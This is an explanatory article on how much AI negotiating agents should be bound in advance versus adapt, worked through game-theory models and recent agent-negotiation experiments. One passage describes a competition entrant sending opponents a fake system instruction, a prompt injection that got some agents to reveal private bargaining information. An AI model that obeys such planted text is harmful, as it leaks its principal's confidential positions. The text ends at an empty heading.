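# Commitment versus responsiveness in AI negotiating agents

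## Bargaining, commitment and responsiveness

An AI negotiating agent is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal, with another party, its counterpart, which may be a person or another program. Whoever sets up the agent must decide how much of its conduct to settle beforehand. The principal can bind the agent to a position, so that the counterpart must take that position as given, or leave it free to adapt to what it learns during the negotiation. Game theorists studied this choice for human bargainers decades before language models could negotiate, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI agents.

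### One sale between two agents

Suppose one agent is selling a used machine and another wants to buy it. The seller would rather keep the machine than sell it for less than 100, and the buyer would rather go without it than pay more than 200. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept rather than have no deal. Any price between the two leaves both parties better off than no sale. The total gain, called the surplus, is 200 − 100 = 100 at any such price, and the price determines only how it is divided. At a price p, the seller gains p − 100 and the buyer gains 200 − p, so a price of 150 gives each of them 50, while 180 gives the seller 80 and the buyer 20. If the agents fail to agree, both parties get 0. Assume for now that each agent knows both reservation prices, though this is rarely true in real negotiations.

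A best response is the choice that leaves a party best off, given what the other party does. If the seller's agent will take nothing under 180, the buyer's best response is to pay 180, because a gain of 20 is better than a gain of 0. If the buyer's agent will pay at most 180, the seller's best response is to ask for 180. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither party can gain by changing its strategy alone. But 120, 150 or any other price in the range could also be an equilibrium outcome. A failed negotiation can also be an equilibrium. If the seller's agent insists on 200 and the buyer's agent offers at most 100, they will never trade, and neither party would gain if only its own agent gave way.

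A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from no deal to a sale at 150 is a Pareto improvement, but raising the price from 150 to 180 is not, since the buyer loses 30. Both parties therefore want a deal but disagree about the price. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) explain that when a game has many equilibria, each player can act out the one that suits it a little better, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. This happens here if the seller's agent holds out for 180 while the buyer's agent holds out for 120.

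If each agent can only hold or yield, the sale becomes the game of Chicken, named after two drivers who steer at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. An agent that holds insists on 80 of the surplus. An agent that yields accepts the other side's terms, or settles at 150 if the other side yields too. The seller's gain comes first in each cell.

| | Buyer's agent holds at 120 | Buyer's agent yields |
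|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent holds at 180** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **Seller's agent yields** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

In Chicken, an agent does better to hold if the other yields (80 rather than 50) and to yield if the other holds (20 rather than 0). In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. Because the right choice in Chicken depends on what a party expects the other to do, each has a reason to try to influence what the other expects.

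### Commitment and responsiveness

A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a loss. Conitzer and Oesterheld remark that having more options does not generally hurt a player, but they give one reason for wanting fewer. Two rivals may take turns disarming, each verifiably removing an option so that the other will then remove one too. In bargaining, the classic reason comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a party that cannot give way may leave the other with no better option than to give way.

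Announcing a position does not by itself commit an agent to it. Suppose the seller's agent writes that 180 is its final price, and the buyer's agent keeps offering 150. The seller, who values the item at 100, would gain 50 by accepting and nothing by refusing. The buyer's agent can work this out too, so it has little reason to raise its offer. But suppose the seller has lodged a deposit of 100 with a third party and will forfeit it on any sale below 180. Selling at 150 would then leave the seller 50 worse off than not selling, so its agent does better to refuse. A deposit of 30 would not be enough, because the seller would still gain 20 by selling at 150.

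A commitment is credible when the counterpart has good reason to believe the committed party will carry it out. This depends partly on the size of the deposit, but the buyer's agent also has to know the deposit exists and be able to check its terms. If the agent never learns of the deposit, the seller has given up some freedom and gained nothing.

Responsiveness is how much an agent's behaviour changes with what it learns during the negotiation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, was an office market in which the company's Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings. One seller's agent asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle. The buyer's agent pointed to the repairs it needed and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed on that price. The seller's agent was not bound to its first price, and how much an unbound agent concedes depends a good deal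 on its judgement. When a weaker model represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bicycle for $38.

An agent can be anywhere between fully bound and fully free. Its degree of rigidity combines how much of its position the designer fixes in advance with how hard that position is to change afterwards, and the two can vary separately. One buyer might fix only a price ceiling of 200 but make it impossible to change. Another might script every offer in detail but keep the power to rewrite the script by text message. It is not obvious which agent is more rigid, and a counterpart would want to treat them quite differently.

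### Three meanings of "firm"

People who call a negotiator firm may mean that the negotiator does not lower a demand. For example, a seller's agent asks for 180 for a machine and is still asking for 180 an hour later. People may instead mean that the negotiator keeps promises. If the agent agrees to sell at 150 and another buyer then offers 170, the first buyer still gets the machine for 150. Or they may mean that the negotiator follows a fixed rule, such as starting at 180, coming down by 10 after every refusal and stopping at 130.

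An agent can be firm in one of these ways and soft in the others. The agent with the rule about refusals may lower its demand five times while still following its rule. An agent that concedes readily may reliably honor whatever it signs, and one with no rule at all may stay at 180 all afternoon and then back out of the deal. A buyer wants the seller's agent to keep its promises, since an agreement is worth little otherwise, but also wants it to concede as readily as possible.

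An agent can also be aggressive without being committed to a position. In a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions, or prompts, for agents built on a large language model. The agents then bargained with one another over a chair, a tenancy and a job. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entrant called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for "ruthless tactics" and dismissed fairness, and whose counterparts routinely walked away. Those instructions set an aim and a tone, but they do not fix a price the agent must hold to or prevent it from conceding in its next message. Evidence that harsh agents do badly is therefore only indirect evidence about committed agents, which could be courteous throughout.

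### Fixed policies and fixed actions

A fixed rule can be responsive. Under the instruction "match any offer above 140", the seller's agent asks for 180 but accepts the buyer's agent's first offer above 140. It would sell at 145 if offered 145 and at 160 if offered 160, but it would refuse 130. Its action depends on the offer even though its policy never changes. Under the instruction "sell at 180 or not at all", the price is fixed as well.

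Game theory builds this distinction into its idea of a strategy. In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player would do after every possible history of play. Conitzer and Oesterheld give two well-known examples for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. A player could fix either plan in advance and never change it. Tit for tat would still respond to the other player's moves throughout the game, whereas grim trigger would respond only to the first defection.

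So the designer has to choose what the policy may depend on, and a counterpart that knows the choice can exploit it. If the buyer's agent does not know the seller's rule about offers above 140, it may well offer 160 and pay it. If it knows the rule, it will offer 141, which leaves the seller with 41 of the surplus and the buyer with 59. Although the seller's rule was meant to be flexible, it works almost like a promise to sell at 141 when the buyer is informed.

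Agents can respond to more than offers. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe companies that combine internal data such as supplier scorecards with news of tariffs and currency movements, so that their systems can tailor a negotiation as conditions change. An agent built on a language model usually also reads whatever the counterpart writes, which exposes it to more obvious dangers. One of the high scorers in the competition sent its opponents what looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. It contained a request for three offers, from opening to best and final, and an assurance that the sender would not see the answers. This trick, which security researchers call prompt injection, got some agents to reveal their private information. An agent that took in only numerical offers would have been safe from it, but could not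 have learned that a buyer could collect the machine tomorrow and pay in cash, which might be worth more to the seller than another 10 on the price.

The designer also has to decide who may change the policy later. Revilla and Saenz sort business systems into assisted, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous ones. An assisted system drafts and advises while people negotiate. A semi-autonomous system can adjust prices within limits that people approve, and at the shipping company Maersk a human expert also approves the final agreement. A fully autonomous system closes the deal itself within guardrails, as Walmart's does when it settles replenishment terms for low-margin goods. Such a system can still be quite rigid, since Walmart's cannot go outside its guardrails even though nobody has to approve its deals. At Maersk, by contrast, a supplier who hears that an offer is final may reasonably wonder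 whether the expert could improve it.

In Anthropic's office market, employees could not step in or change their agents' instructions once trading had begun. The agents were free to choose how to haggle, but their instructions came from an interview of less than ten minutes. One employee ended up with the same model of snowboard that he already owned. Anthropic said it did not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, the company has since considered how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation. It has also explored having the user supply a signed document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would at least record which parts of the policy the agent has no authority to alter. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön*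 (2026), a Swedish account of the same story, presents the company's problem as one of loyalty: how a machine can serve its client without disregarding the counterpart.

### Negotiating agents in use

Businesses already face these choices. In 2022, Walmart began using an automated platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Vaccaro and colleagues note that by 2023, AI agents were negotiating legal contracts with each other. In June 2026, MIT Sloan listed Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the corporations that use agents for supplier deals at scale. Consumers are some way behind. The office market produced 186 deals among 69 employees, worth just over $4,000 in total, with agents negotiating for both sides.

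Software also allows some kinds of commitment that are hard for people. Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at MIT, told Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that AI negotiators "are not just digital versions of human negotiators". Conitzer and Oesterheld set out the differences that matter most here. One program can read another's source code, or run a copy of it to predict its choice, whereas a human buyer can only guess at a human seller's resolve. A programmer can add code that rules out particular strategies, and the other side can check that code. Different people may also send copies of the same program to bargain for them. If both parties to the machine sale do that, and the program always makes the same choice in either role, only two outcomes in the table remain possible: both agents yield and each party gets 50, or both hold and neither gets anything.

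Most current agents are harder to read, and harder to bind to a commitment, than a program whose code removes an option. They run on language models whose behavior depends on a prompt in ordinary language, which constrains them less strictly than code does. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which employees' agents traded books, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

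## Working out what a binding commitment would gain

Two agents that know each other's reservation prices can still haggle over the machine indefinitely. At any price between 100 and 200, at least one party would have settled for less. If the seller's agent insists on 180, the buyer's agent can reason that the seller would rather take 150 than nothing, and at 150 it can reason the same way about 120. The seller's agent can likewise reason that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the machine. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "there is no resting place." A party gives way because it thinks the other will hold out, and the other holds out because it expects the first to give way.

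Schelling looked to bargainers' tactics to explain the outcome, above all the tactic of deliberately and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom to choose. If one party visibly cannot retreat, the other must accept the price offered or go without a deal. He borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law, where it refers to the last moment at which someone could still have prevented a collision. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to yield if he realises this. In bargaining, the committed party leaves the final decision to the other side, after making sure that the other side's best choice is the one the committed party wants.

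Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he constantly saw it in practice. His essay on the idea became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits that book with a decisive influence on game theory. Most theorists in the 1950s studied models that recorded only what each group of players could secure by cooperating, and so left out who could bind themselves, when, and who knew about it.

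### The house buyer's bet

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so a mere statement won't convince him. The buyer has to change what he would really gain by paying more. If he wants the house mainly because he works nearby, he could lower its value to him by relocating his firm, but that would leave him as badly off as paying the full price. Instead he makes a recorded and enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now gain him $3,000 but lose him $5,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

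Like the seller's deposit in the machine sale, the stake has to be large enough. To fix the price at $16,000, it must be at least the $4,000 the buyer hopes to save.

The bet can fail even if it is large enough. Like the deposit, it gains nothing if the seller never hears of it, and Schelling called an unseen commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility". The courts may not enforce bets. The seller may also keep the house out of spite.

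A cleverer seller would go to the third party, who collects nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. The seller can offer this person, say, $200 to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party does better to take the $200, and then any price up to $20,000 is possible again. The bet was vulnerable because it only moved money between people, all of whom could join the negotiation. Schelling suggested betting with many people at once, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined firms that would hold such contracts as a business and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

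### An agent with instructions it cannot change

Schelling also considered a buyer acting for a board of directors that has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A messenger carrying a final offer is in much the same position if he is too far from home to receive new orders before time runs out. Such agents may privately think that a concession would be sensible, but they have no power to make one. A similar constraint helps a government whose negotiators are bound by a law that the legislature will not reconvene to change. It also helps union officials who have stirred up their members to expect $2 an hour and would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60.

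An agent can also help by having different incentives from its principal. An insurance company that threatens to sue over a damaged car is more convincing than the driver would be, because the company has to protect its reputation for later accidents.

Now suppose the buyer of the machine locks its agent at 120 and the seller's agent can verify this. The seller gains 20 by selling at 120 and nothing by refusing, so its agent should sell. The buyer gains 80, compared with 50 at an even split. The surplus is still 100, so the lock has only moved 30 from the seller to the buyer.

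By the same arithmetic, the buyer should lock its agent at 101 and gain 99. But a seller who gives up only 1 by refusing might refuse out of irritation, or because the buyer has slightly misjudged the seller's reservation price. Schelling warned that all such tactics risk fixing a position beyond what the other side can concede. The sale would also fail if the seller had meanwhile locked its own agent at 180, as in Schelling's example of bargainers whose binding letters cross in the post.

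The value of the lock also depends on what it covers. If it covers only the price, the seller's agent can agree to 120 and ask for another 30 for delivery. The committed side can then concede without openly breaking its word, so the commitment is worth less from the start. Schelling described a similar move in wage talks, where one side replaces part of the wage with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly rate.

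One side may be better able to commit than the other. Schelling imagined a society in which some people treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everyone knows who they are. A buyer from this group who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while a seller from outside it who says "$19,000" is only bargaining. A principal whose agent runs on inspectable code could have a similar advantage over one whose agent follows a private prompt.

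### The leader's advantage in numbers

In a Stackelberg model, the leader makes a choice it cannot take back, and the follower sees that choice before responding. The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can raise its profit by fixing a large output before its rival chooses. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show how much the leader gains by committing first. The row player chooses U or D, the column player chooses L or R, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

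| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the row player should choose U, which pays 1 more than D whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out and chooses L, so each gets 1. But if the row player visibly commits to D, the column player's best response is R, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1, even though D pays less than U in both columns. Announcing D without being bound to it would not work, because the row player would still gain 1 by switching to U.

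The row player can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which means choosing its action at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose it commits to playing D with probability q and U otherwise. The column player expects a payoff of q from R and 1 − q from L, so it chooses R whenever q is above one half. The row player then expects 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q. This is 2.49 at q = 0.51, and it approaches 2.5 as q falls towards one half.

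At exactly one half, the column player is indifferent between L and R, but the row player gets 2.5 from R and only 0.5 from L. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, which analyses the same payoffs, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because otherwise there is no well-defined best commitment.

In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that this fragility is typical of mixed commitments. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader almost surely has a single best commitment. This is either a fixed action to which the follower has just one best reply, or a mixture to which the follower has another equally good reply that hurts the leader. Moving away from the tie makes a mixture safer. At q = 0.51, a column player that carelessly chooses L loses only 0.02 but makes the row player lose 2. At q = 0.6,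 the column player would lose 0.2 by the same mistake, which gives it ten times as much reason to be careful. The row player gives up just 0.09 for this protection.

A mixed commitment also requires the follower to know the odds without seeing the draw. If the column player saw the result of a fair coin, it would answer U with L and D with R, and the row player would average 1.5, which is less than it would get by committing to D. Airport security can come closer to the right conditions, because an attacker might watch for weeks and learn how often guards check a gate without learning where they will be tomorrow. A seller's agent in a single sale has no such record, so it would have to let the buyer's agent inspect the code that sets the odds.

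### When leading helps and when it hurts

In the machine sale, the seller gains nothing by committing its agent to a random choice. Suppose the agent, in the game of Chicken, holds at 180 with probability h and yields otherwise. The buyer's agent does best to yield once h reaches 0.6, and the seller then expects 80h + 50(1 − h). This is largest when h is 1, so the seller's best commitment is to always hold. The buyer's agent would then lose 20 by resisting, so the result does not depend on how it breaks a tie.

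Committing to a fixed action can also hurt the leader. In rock-paper-scissors, a player bound to choose rock loses every time. A buyer who must announce which of a supplier's two warehouses it will inspect may find that only that one is in order. Conitzer notes that in games like rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the best mixed commitment is the same as the equilibrium strategy, so committing to it neither helps nor hurts the leader.

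von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a more general result about two-player games in which the leader can commit to any mixture. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. They are also at least as high as in correlated equilibria, where an outside signal helps the players coordinate. Part of the reason is simple. The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played anyway, and the follower's old reply is then still a best response. With three or more players, most of their conclusions no longer hold, so a buyer that faces several competing sellers cannot rely on them.

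A leader that can only partially commit has less protection. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study leaders that can restrict themselves only to certain sets of actions. If these sets are separate intervals that together cover all the options, like a series of price bands, the leader's payoff falls between what it would get without commitment and its full Stackelberg payoff. With other kinds of sets, the leader may do worse than if it could not commit at all.

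If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is bound to cooperate unconditionally, the other does best by defecting. A commitment can help in this game only if it depends on what the other player does.

### A commitment the follower sees imperfectly

So far the follower has always seen the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the leader's advantage. His example has the same structure as the row and column game. Suppose the column player receives a report of the row player's action that is wrong 1 time in 100. If the column player is certain that the row player has committed to D, it will treat any report of U as a mistake and choose R. The row player then does better by choosing U, for a payoff of 3. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore U and L, with a payoff of 1 each, and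 the column player ignores the report.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. If reports are wrong with a small probability e, there is also an equilibrium in which the row player chooses D with probability 1 − e and U with probability e. A report of U is then as likely to be true as false, so the column player can't dismiss it. The column player always answers a report of D with R, and answers a report of U with R just often enough to make the row player indifferent between its two actions. The row player's expected payoff is about 1.99 with 1% noise and 1.88 with 10%, close to the 2 it would get with perfect observation. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example and found one with a high probability of commitment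 whenever the report is at least 75% accurate.

The bad equilibrium also exists, so theory alone does not determine what players will do. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a game of this kind on economics students in Berlin. Followers received reports that were always right, wrong 1% of the time or wrong 10% of the time, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level. In the first round, 15 leaders committed when reports were perfect, but only 7 did with 10% noise. By the fifth round, 19 leaders were committing with 1% noise and 14 with 10%. In a separate ten-round session with 10% noise, the number of committed leaders rose from 3 to 9 out of 11.

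The leaders kept their advantage because most followers believed the report. Across the noisy sessions, followers who received a report of commitment failed to give way in only 16 of 212 cases. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to commit, but it depends on followers believing the report, and an agent that reasoned like Bagwell's follower would ignore the report. Even with perfect reports, two followers in the second round showed the spite that Schelling had mentioned, giving up money to punish leaders who had taken the larger share.

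Checking a commitment may also take time or money. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of checking leaves equilibrium payoffs as they would be if the follower could not check at all. A follower that is already sure what it would find has no reason to check. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that real followers are almost never that sure, because the leader may be irrational or have unexpected preferences. If a follower has any doubt that matters to its own choice, checking is worth something to it, and the leader's commitment can then have value too.

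They also consider a leader that does not know whether the follower will see its action. In their example, the leader gets 7 by leading successfully and 6 without any commitment. If it abandons the commitment, it gets 6 from a follower that sees this and 10 from one that does not. It therefore has reason to keep the commitment only if the chance of being seen is at least 75%. A seller could face the same problem with an automated buyer that makes hundreds of small purchases and inspects only some of the agents it deals with.

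### Instructions the counterpart cannot see

A principal can give an agent binding instructions and keep them private. Suppose the row player secretly orders its agent to play D. If the column player believed this and chose R, the row player would do better to order U instead and collect 3. The column player cannot tell which order was given, so it chooses L. Katz (1991) argued more generally in *Game-Playing Agents* that hidden contracts with agents do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes when everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

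These conditions usually do not hold, as Katz pointed out. Terms that a principal writes only to motivate an agent or share risk with it may then commit the agent as a side effect. For instance, a company might pay its buyers a bonus for staying under budget only to control spending. A supplier that knows how such companies usually pay their buyers could reasonably expect a tough negotiator, even if it never sees the contract.

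Hidden instructions can also matter when the parties move in turn. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) illustrates this with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the machine sale, suppose the seller's agent can name a single price, either 180 or 120. A free buyer's agent would accept both, so the seller's agent names 180. If the buyer has openly bound its agent to refuse 180, the seller's agent names 120. If the buyer's instructions are hidden but unchangeable, both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the seller's side expects.

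If the buyer's side can rewrite the instructions after the offer arrives, the advantage normally disappears. Accepting a price of 180 brings 20 and refusing it brings nothing, so everyone on the buyer's side would want to lift the ban. But Gerratana and Koçkesen found that in some games the commitment can survive if the person who must approve the change cannot see what the other side offered. That person cannot tell whether the request is justified, and may refuse it.

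### What must hold before a commitment is worth anything

For the buyer of the machine, who is thinking of locking an agent at 120, the conditions are these:

1. The seller must be able to accept. If its true reservation price is 125, the lock destroys a sale that would have brought the two parties 75 between them.
2. The lock must get the buyer a better price than it would have got anyway. If the seller's agent would have come down to 120 in any case, the buyer has given up its flexibility for nothing.
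3. Giving way must cost the buyer more than it brings. A penalty for paying above 120 has to be at least 80, because a price just over 120 would still leave the buyer a gain of almost 80. Taking away the agent's authority to pay more works too, provided that the agent cannot get it back during the negotiation.
4. The seller's agent must learn of the lock before the seller has bound itself to a higher price. It also has to understand the terms, have enough reason to check them, and trust what it finds.
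5. Nobody who could lift the lock may be open to persuasion while the negotiation lasts. This includes the buyer, who will be tempted to rewrite the instructions as soon as the seller's agent refuses 120.
6. The seller must have enough to lose by refusing. A gain of 20 may outweigh some annoyance or a small error in the buyer's estimate, while a gain of 1 probably would not.

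## Estimating the risk that both sides commit

Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine can bargain only by letter, and a letter binds its writer once signed. The seller signs a letter demanding 180. Before it arrives, the buyer signs one offering 120. Neither can now give way, so the deal fails, although each would have preferred the other's terms to no deal. Schelling used crossing letters like these to show that a party about to commit must consider how likely it is that the other has already committed, or will commit before the news arrives.

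The payoffs from the game of Chicken give a rough estimate. Holding is the better choice only if the other side holds less than 60% of the time. If each party signs 60% of the time, neither can do better by changing how often it signs. Their letters then conflict in 36% of sales, and each party gains 32 on average, compared with 50 if neither signed.

Schelling added that being unreachable can help. A party that cannot receive letters cannot be deterred by one, so a counterpart that knows this must avoid the clash by itself. An agent that cannot read the other side's proof of commitment might have the same advantage, provided the other side knows this.

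### Demands that may be hard to withdraw

Schelling's letters always bind, but he thought that in practice neither side knows exactly how strong a commitment is. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) first formalized this idea. In its model, both parties state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns how damaging it would be to back down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's terms. A union leader, for example, may learn only after announcing a wage demand how angry the members would be about a lower one. If backing down would be very damaging for both parties, they deadlock, even though both chose their demands rationally.

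Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, studies a version in which both parties see both costs before deciding whether to retreat. His example is the campaigner Anna Hazare's dispute with the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew beforehand which side the public would take. Once rallies and polls showed strong support for Hazare, he had more to lose by retreating than the government did, and the government gave way.

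In the simplest case, backing down costs a party either nothing or more than the whole surplus. Each party independently has probability q of facing the high cost. Suppose the buyer asks for half the surplus, and the seller asks for nearly all of it instead of the other half.

- With probability 1 − q, the seller can retreat for free and still gets half.
- With probability q(1 − q), the seller is stuck but the buyer is not, so the seller gets nearly everything.
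- With probability q², both are stuck and neither gets anything.

The seller's expected share is therefore about (1 − q)/2 + q(1 − q), which is more than half whenever q is below one half. The share is 56% at q = 0.3, so the seller is right to overreach, but it falls to 26% at q = 0.8.

Dutta shows that when the probability q that a commitment holds is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock, because a party that demands too much can usually back down without penalty. When q is higher, demanding too much is risky enough that compatible demands are stable. But the parties may still end up in an equilibrium that leads to deadlock, which happens in 81% of cases when q = 0.9.

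### Attempts that succeed with a fixed probability

In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a model that predicts conflict more firmly. Miettinen reviews it in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), a chapter in a collection edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman. Before bargaining starts, each party may try to bind itself to a share of the surplus, without seeing what the other does. The attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the party free. If neither party is bound, they reach an ordinary agreement, which we can take to be an equal split. If only one is bound, the other accepts its terms. If both are bound to incompatible shares, there is no deal.

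Suppose the buyer attempts to take everything. If the seller stays flexible, it gets nothing when the attempt succeeds and half when it fails, for an expected share of (1 − q)/2. If the seller also attempts to take everything, it gets everything when only its own attempt succeeds and half when both fail:

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 = (1 − q²)/2.

This is larger than (1 − q)/2 for any q between 0 and 1, so the seller should make the attempt. The seller should also make the attempt if the buyer stays flexible, because the seller then expects (1 + q)/2 instead of one half. The same reasoning applies to the buyer, so both make the attempt and clash with probability q².

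At q = 0.8, the expected gains from the machine sale, with the seller's first, are:

| | Buyer attempts to take everything | Buyer stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller attempts to take everything** | 18, 18 | 90, 10 |
| **Seller stays flexible** | 10, 90 | 50, 50 |

If both parties try to commit, they clash in 64% of sales and gain 18 each on average, though each would gain 50 if both stayed flexible. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Chicken. Even a seller that is sure the buyer will try to commit should try too, because the buyer's attempt fails one time in five, and the seller does better if it is committed when that happens.

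A more modest commitment does not solve the problem. Committing to half the surplus gains a party nothing over staying flexible, so even a slight drawback to committing rules it out. And if the other party will stay flexible, asking for more is always better.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The result changes when commitments are perfectly reliable (q = 1). A seller facing a buyer committed to taking everything then gets nothing whatever it does, so it may as well save the cost of committing. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, analysed this case with a small cost and found two equilibria in which one party takes the whole surplus. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which the parties usually clash. If the cost is 1% of the surplus and each party either commits to taking everything or stays flexible, each commits 98% of the time, so they clash in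 about 96% of cases.

The cost of committing also matters when q is below 1. If the counterpart attempts to take everything, making the same attempt raises a party's expected share by only q(1 − q)/2. At q = 0.8 the gain is 8% of the surplus, so a seller that would have to pay 10 to set up its commitment should stay flexible. At q = 0.99 the gain is about half a percent.

The calculation also assumes that the two attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that one escrow service holds both parties' deposits, and that an outage would release both deposits. Both commitments then hold or both fail. A seller that matches the buyer's attempt is never bound while the buyer is free, so it expects (1 − q)/2, the same as it would get by staying flexible. If the attempt costs anything, the seller should stay flexible. If both parties made the attempt anyway, they would clash with probability q rather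 than q².

So far each party has chosen without seeing the other's attempt. Miettinen reports that Li, and later Chung and Wood, found that the clash disappears if one party can see the other's attempt, including the exact demand, before choosing. At q = 0.8, a seller that goes first can attempt to secure slightly less than 87.5% of the surplus. The buyer then stays flexible because it expects a little more from doing so than from attempting to take everything. The seller gains about 80 on average and the buyer about 20, with no clashes. The buyer needs to see only the attempt, not whether it succeeded. But a little noise in the reported demand can bring the clash back, for the reason Bagwell gave. Both parties also now have a motive to go first.

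When everyone has to agree, adding parties makes a clash more likely. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study commitments that last for one round and may fail through a "loophole", such as new evidence that undermines a government's stated reason for its position. When three parties all make the most aggressive commitment, a deal needs at least two loopholes. If each commitment holds with probability 0.8, this happens in about 10% of rounds, whereas two parties would reach a deal in 36%. If any two of the three can make a deal, the problem goes away, because the proposer can leave out whichever party demands the most. So a buyer that needs all three of its suppliers to agree faces a much greater risk than one that needs any two.

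### When a larger demand is easier to resist

In the model with a fixed q, a demand for everything is as likely to hold as a demand for slightly more than half. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, assumes instead that the penalty for conceding grows the further a party retreats. A large demand then has a drawback, because it leaves the counterpart too little to make giving in worth the penalty.

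Suppose each party announces a price and forfeits 1 for every 1 it then concedes. The seller announces 190. If the buyer announces 170, it will refuse to pay 190, because the penalty of 20 would exceed its gain of 10. The seller will accept 170, because a gain of 70 less a penalty of 20 is better than no sale. The buyer therefore gains 30, rather than the 10 it would have gained if it had accepted 190 from the start.

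A seller that announced 160 would be safe from this tactic. The buyer would have to announce a price below 120 to make its own retreat unaffordable. Accepting that price would bring the seller less than 20 and cost it more than 40, so the seller would refuse too, and the buyer does better to pay 160.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, works out which agreements are stable in a single round of this kind. If the seller loses k₁ and the buyer k₂ for each unit conceded, the buyer's share divided by the seller's must lie between k₂/(1 + k₁) and (1 + k₂)/k₁. When k₁ and k₂ are both 1, the price can be anywhere from about 133 to 167. Raising k₁ to 3 moves the range to between 160 and 180, so the seller benefits from making its own retreat harder. If k₁ is 300 and k₂ is 100, the price is always close to 175.

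In the later paper, the parties can bargain over many rounds. As the penalty for retreating becomes prohibitive for both, only one division of the surplus remains possible, provided that the parties never settle into a plan that both know they could improve on. This division is the Kalai bargaining solution, in which the parties' gains stand in a fixed ratio that depends on each party's penalty for retreating and patience. If they are equally patient and the seller's penalty is three times the buyer's, the seller gets three quarters of the surplus. Parties that do not know each other well may take longer to agree, starting with extreme demands and softening them over several rounds.

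These results suggest that two parties could have very strong commitments without clashing, but the results hold only if both parties know the costs and the penalty grows with the size of the retreat. The house buyer's penalty was fixed, however. He would have forfeited $5,000 whether he paid one dollar too much or the full value of the house.

### Weak and short-lived commitments

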